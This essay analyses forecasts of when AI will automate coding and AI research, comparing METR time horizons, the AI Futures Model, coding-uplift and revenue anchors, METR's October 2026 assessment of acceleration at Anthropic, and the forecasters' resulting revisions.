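In an exchange with Kokotajlo about t-AGI, Ngo guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half. Kokotajlo then wrote out both of their views year by year. He put a question mark over Ngo's column, which was his own reading of Ngo's answer.

| Year | Ngo's view, in seconds | Kokotajlo's view, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 5 | 15 |
| 2025 | 25 | 100 |
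| 2026 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2027 | 500 | Infinity |

Ngo's column goes on to a million seconds in 2032.

METR's figures are a poor test of these guesses because they measure something different. Sixteen hours is 57,600 seconds, almost 30 times Kokotajlo's number for 2026 and nearly 600 times Ngo's, so both guesses would look far too low. But the two scales already differed in 2023, when METR's best horizon was about four minutes and the guesses were one second and five seconds. Kokotajlo explained that his numbers meant AI could do "pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks" of that length or less, as well as a hard-working expert could. METR asks for a 50% success rate on software tasks and doesn't require the system to beat anyone. Nobody has measured t-AGI, so the right number for 2026 is unknown.

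Comparing growth instead of levels removes some of the mismatch. From 2023 to 2026, Ngo's column rises 100-fold and Kokotajlo's rises 400-fold, while METR's best horizon rose at least 240-fold. METR's figure is still for software, where AI companies have trained their models hardest, and the 16 hours is a lower bound from a test with few hard tasks left. The results so far don't show which forecast is more accurate.

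Their real disagreement was about how automating AI research would affect progress. Kokotajlo thought that AI systems able to do nearly all 2,000-second tasks would automate much of AI research, so that systems could do 10,000-second tasks within a year and progress would then speed up further. He expected Ngo to measure the growth rate and assume that it would continue for years. Kokotajlo would instead use the rate to guess how long was left before progress "goes critical", and would watch for signs that AI research was speeding up. A forecaster who shares his view needs to model AI research as well as chart time horizons.

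### A range of thresholds in *AI 2027*

The timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* moved in that direction in April 2025. It used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive, and both used a range of guesses for human level.

The first method extended METR's time horizons. The forecasters set ranges for the doubling time, the horizon a superhuman coder would need and the chance that growth would change pace. A simulation repeatedly drew a value from each range and calculated when the trend would reach the required horizon. Growth could speed up through the superexponential curves that titotal later criticised or because AI had begun to do AI research. Diminishing returns could also slow it, but only once growth in computing power slowed in 2029. The simulation also included the delay between a company having a system and releasing it.

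The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", began with RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems that METR also uses. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human scores on it. They then added time for each way a programmer's job at an AI company differs from the test, such as having large codebases or slower feedback. This replaces one large guess about the threshold with several smaller ones, which are easier to debate separately but still hard to measure.

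Uncertainty about the threshold widens the range of forecast dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks a month, a year and a forty-year career are equally likely to be the right threshold. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes and doubling every four months, the trend reaches the threshold after 20, 34 or 56 months. Using only one of these thresholds would make the forecast date look much more certain than it is.

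Spreads like this also have a long tail on the late side, because a system can't arrive before today but can arrive decades from now. That is why the year in the scenario's title differs from the forecasters' medians. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median was December 2028, and that of a METR staff member who helped with the forecast was October 2027. Three forecasters at the company FutureSearch averaged January 2032.

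METR's simple extrapolation of the faster trend had also given 2027, for a one-month horizon. The AI Futures Project called this "kind of a coincidence". Its forecast used a milestone that was harder to reach than METR's but gave more weight to accelerating growth. These two differences happened to cancel out, so the matching dates did not confirm either forecast.

If nobody knows what horizon human programmers have, though, averaging several people's opinions into a spread shows how unsure they are but doesn't make the quantity any better defined.

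### Modelling what drives the curve

In the AI Futures Model of December 2025, the curve is a result of the calculation. The central quantity, as in Cotra's 2020 report, is effective compute (computation adjusted for software efficiency). The model moves forward in small steps of time, and each step goes roughly as follows:

1. Human programmers and AI agents together supply an amount of coding labour. The better the AI, the larger the share of coding it can take over.
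2. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. "Research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, determines how much progress each experiment yields.
4. The progress makes the software more efficient. Effective compute rises, AI gets better at coding and develops better taste, and the next step goes faster.

The main inputs are projections of how many researchers companies will employ and how much computing power they will have, along with estimates of how quickly AI's coding and research taste improve as effective compute grows. In August 2026, for example, Lifland's central setting was that the best researchers' taste is worth four times a median researcher's. The model also includes factors that slow progress. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and since August the model has allowed for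 the time it takes to retrain an AI system before it benefits from a new algorithm.

Modelling the causes of progress answers the continuation objection better than pointing to past trends that lasted. If investors stopped paying for larger data centres, a line through METR's points would continue unchanged, while the model would give slower progress and a later date. But the model's relationships between inputs and abilities are also extrapolations. Nobody has observed how an AI company progresses when AI does 90% of its coding, so the model's predictions for that stage depend on judgement or on curves fitted to much lower levels of automation.

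The model still needed a threshold. Its first milestone is the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An executive could in principle say whether that condition held, but to place it on the curve, the forecasters had to estimate how much effective compute it would take. They did so by guessing the 80% time horizon an automated coder would have. Human level was now one of the model's 33 parameters instead of the endpoint of a trend line, but forecasters knew no better where it lay.

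### From three years to one

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, citing how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6. Dividing the threshold by three removes log2(3), or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by about six months.

His median for the automated coder moved by much more than that, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. At the same time, the forecasters had switched to METR's larger task suite, added results for three new models and raised their estimate of how much AI already helps with coding. They had also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to four for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

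In a rough calculation, the faster doubling time shortens the forecast about three times as much as the lower threshold does. METR put the best public models' 80% horizon at about an hour and a half in May 2026. On a plain exponential, reaching three years of work (6,000 hours) takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old doubling time and 48 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the requirement to one year cuts that to 41 or 42 months. The medians moved less than these figures suggest because growth in the full model accelerates anyway. Lifland's forecast also suggests that the doubling time mattered more, since his median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's and the update mentions no change in his required horizon.

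Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need because a model with a horizon of roughly half a day did more useful work than he had expected. He had no new information about how long human projects are. This is a sensible way to learn about an unknown threshold, but it makes the threshold depend on how impressive the latest model seems. One impressive release can then shorten the forecast in two ways, by raising the curve and by lowering the threshold.

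### Coding uplift and revenue

By August the forecasters had lost confidence in using the time horizon to predict when the automated coder would arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knew which horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does. People also disagreed about how sharply horizons would accelerate, which could change the predicted date enormously. The forecasters added two other anchors for estimating the effective compute that an automated coder needs, and each weighted the three himself.

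Their favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity they extend is uplift minus 1, which they assume doubles at a steady rate:

time left = doubling time × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

- u is the uplift today.
- U is the uplift an automated coder would bring.

Kokotajlo's central values were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These values imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in about May 2028.

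The threshold matters less here than it did on METR's scale. The full model implies an uplift of 32 at the milestone, and using that instead of 20 adds only three and a half months. The plausible range is narrow because AI does nearly all the coding at either uplift. If the work AI takes over needed no time, a team would go 20 times as fast once AI did 95% of its coding and 32 times as fast at about 97%. By contrast, the thresholds of a month and a career on METR's scale are very different amounts of work.

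Most of the uncertainty is now in the starting value, which is how much AI speeds up programmers today. METR had spent years measuring time horizons, but people disagree about the size of this speedup. The table changes only the starting value and keeps Kokotajlo's other values.

| Coding uplift today | Where the figure comes from | Wait for an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's test of newly recruited developers | 44 months |
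| 1.2 | METR's test of developers from its earlier study | 33 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 13 months |

The two lowest figures come from experiments. METR (2026) compared how long open-source developers took on tasks with and without AI. Its February update estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, though both 95% intervals include zero. In the original study, from early 2025, AI had made developers 19% slower. METR warned that the true speed-up could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI were dropping out of the experiment. Kokotajlo therefore treats the lowest figure, 1.04, as something like a lower bound. The dropout problem will probably get worse, because fewer developers will agree to work without AI as it becomes more helpful.

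Surveys err in the other direction. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, one of 4. Uplift minus 1 would then have doubled about every two months, but METR's first study found that developers' estimates of their speed can be quite wrong. Lifland and colleagues argue that the growth rate would still be usable if the bias were constant. Kokotajlo settled on a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower.

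Kwa (2026) tried to estimate productivity from the amount of code produced, without relying on experiments or surveys. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line is as good and as concise as before, he argued, standard economic models all imply that coding agents make the company's researchers more than twice as productive. He noted that others at METR disagreed. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about code quality, because AI can very easily produce long-winded code.

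The second new anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue is easy to observe and has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess a company's annual revenue when it first reaches the automated coder. This guess is much less constrained than their guess for uplift. At their central revenue growth rates of five- to sevenfold a year, a tenfold error in the required revenue moves the date by 14 to 17 months.

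Revenue can also grow for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as a company using more of its computing power to serve customers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year and becoming a larger part of the total, while OpenAI had been growing only three- to fourfold. Extending the trend in total revenue assumes that Anthropic can keep growing this fast after it becomes most of the market.

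Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when all three anchors gave him nearly the same date for the automated coder. He says he guessed the inputs without working out what they implied. But he chose every input himself, and the August update concedes that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if three people who hadn't discussed AI timelines had each supplied one anchor.

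So the new anchors still require a threshold. Using revenue replaces one arbitrary number with another. Uplift is a better anchor because its threshold follows more closely from the meaning of the milestone, and because people disagree about a present quantity that could be measured.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Four METR researchers then studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. They saw internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and data on training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

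METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its overall judgement, which also draws on evidence it couldn't publish, is that progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It presents that range as a judgement, though Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval.

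The estimate depends a good deal on the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of handling the benchmarks and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The lower values fall outside the published interval, which can't account for uncertainty about which method is right. Anthropic had reported 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's estimate is higher because METR added newer, unreleased models.

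METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

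Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Their agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

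Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of rapid takeoff who thought the report "is missing too much". It also mentions critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment from AI companies but does accept free access to their models. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also criticised Anthropic, concluding that the risk report the company published in August understated the acceleration.

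Even so, this is the evidence Kokotajlo said in 2023 he would look for. It bears directly on the step in the AI Futures Model where AI begins to speed up its own development, and it doesn't require deciding how long a human task can be.

### What a doubled pace would mean for researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. She did not work on METR's study and has not seen the redacted evidence, so she reasons only from the published result.

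Effective compute grows at a rate of a + s, where a is the growth rate of training compute and s is the rate of software improvement. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the growth rate of effective compute requires software to improve at a rate of 2(a + s) − a, which is 2 + a/s times its old rate. If software previously contributed one to two times as much growth as training compute, this factor is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

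Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In the simple model she uses, progress is proportional to the square root of labour and to the square root of experiment compute. To improve software two to three times as fast with the same computers, a company therefore needs four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. She estimates an uplift of very roughly 10.

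That is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but the two numbers only weakly support each other. The required uplift would be smaller if labour mattered more than computing power, and the staff figure comes from the polls that METR distrusted. The gap from the forecasters' August estimate is more informative. Putting an uplift of 10 into Kokotajlo's formula for coding leaves 1.1 doublings, or between five and six months, before an automated coder, so changing the estimate of present uplift alone would have cut the forecast wait by three-quarters.

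### The November forecasts

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on a different milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This milestone is reached, roughly, when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A superhuman AI researcher must do more than an automated coder, because it must also decide what to research. The update also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and is the group's closest equivalent to AGI.

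| Update | Milestone | Forecaster | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | Around the end of 2028 | 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland | About 2030 | 2027 |

The August update had moved the dates only slightly. In November the forecasters also gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

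Lifland and colleagues read METR's study as showing that progress is 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. Their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the group.

They responded with several simple extrapolations that don't use time horizons. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste puts the superhuman AI researcher in mid- to late 2027. Anthropic's records of how much of its research AI has automated point to late 2027, and self-reported labour uplift points to mid-2028. The group also kept only the simulated histories from its main model in which the AI-driven speed-up had reached 1.7 by November. The median date in those histories was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates, because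 it implied that the speed-up had been growing more slowly.

Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is right and only its settings were wrong. But here it keeps only a small fraction of the simulations, and a result so unlikely under the model may mean the model itself is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but could not reach strong conclusions. The simple extrapolations aren't independent checks either, since most of them use data from the same company over the same year.

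The forecast is also sensitive to METR's uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold, which METR would not find surprising, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.24-fold. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, so most of the reason for the revision would disappear. At the high end of METR's range, the speed-up from AI would be 2.6-fold, and even the November dates might be too late.

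In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. In his view, anyone who had to change their mind this much should have done so months earlier, given what OpenAI and Anthropic were already saying about their progress.
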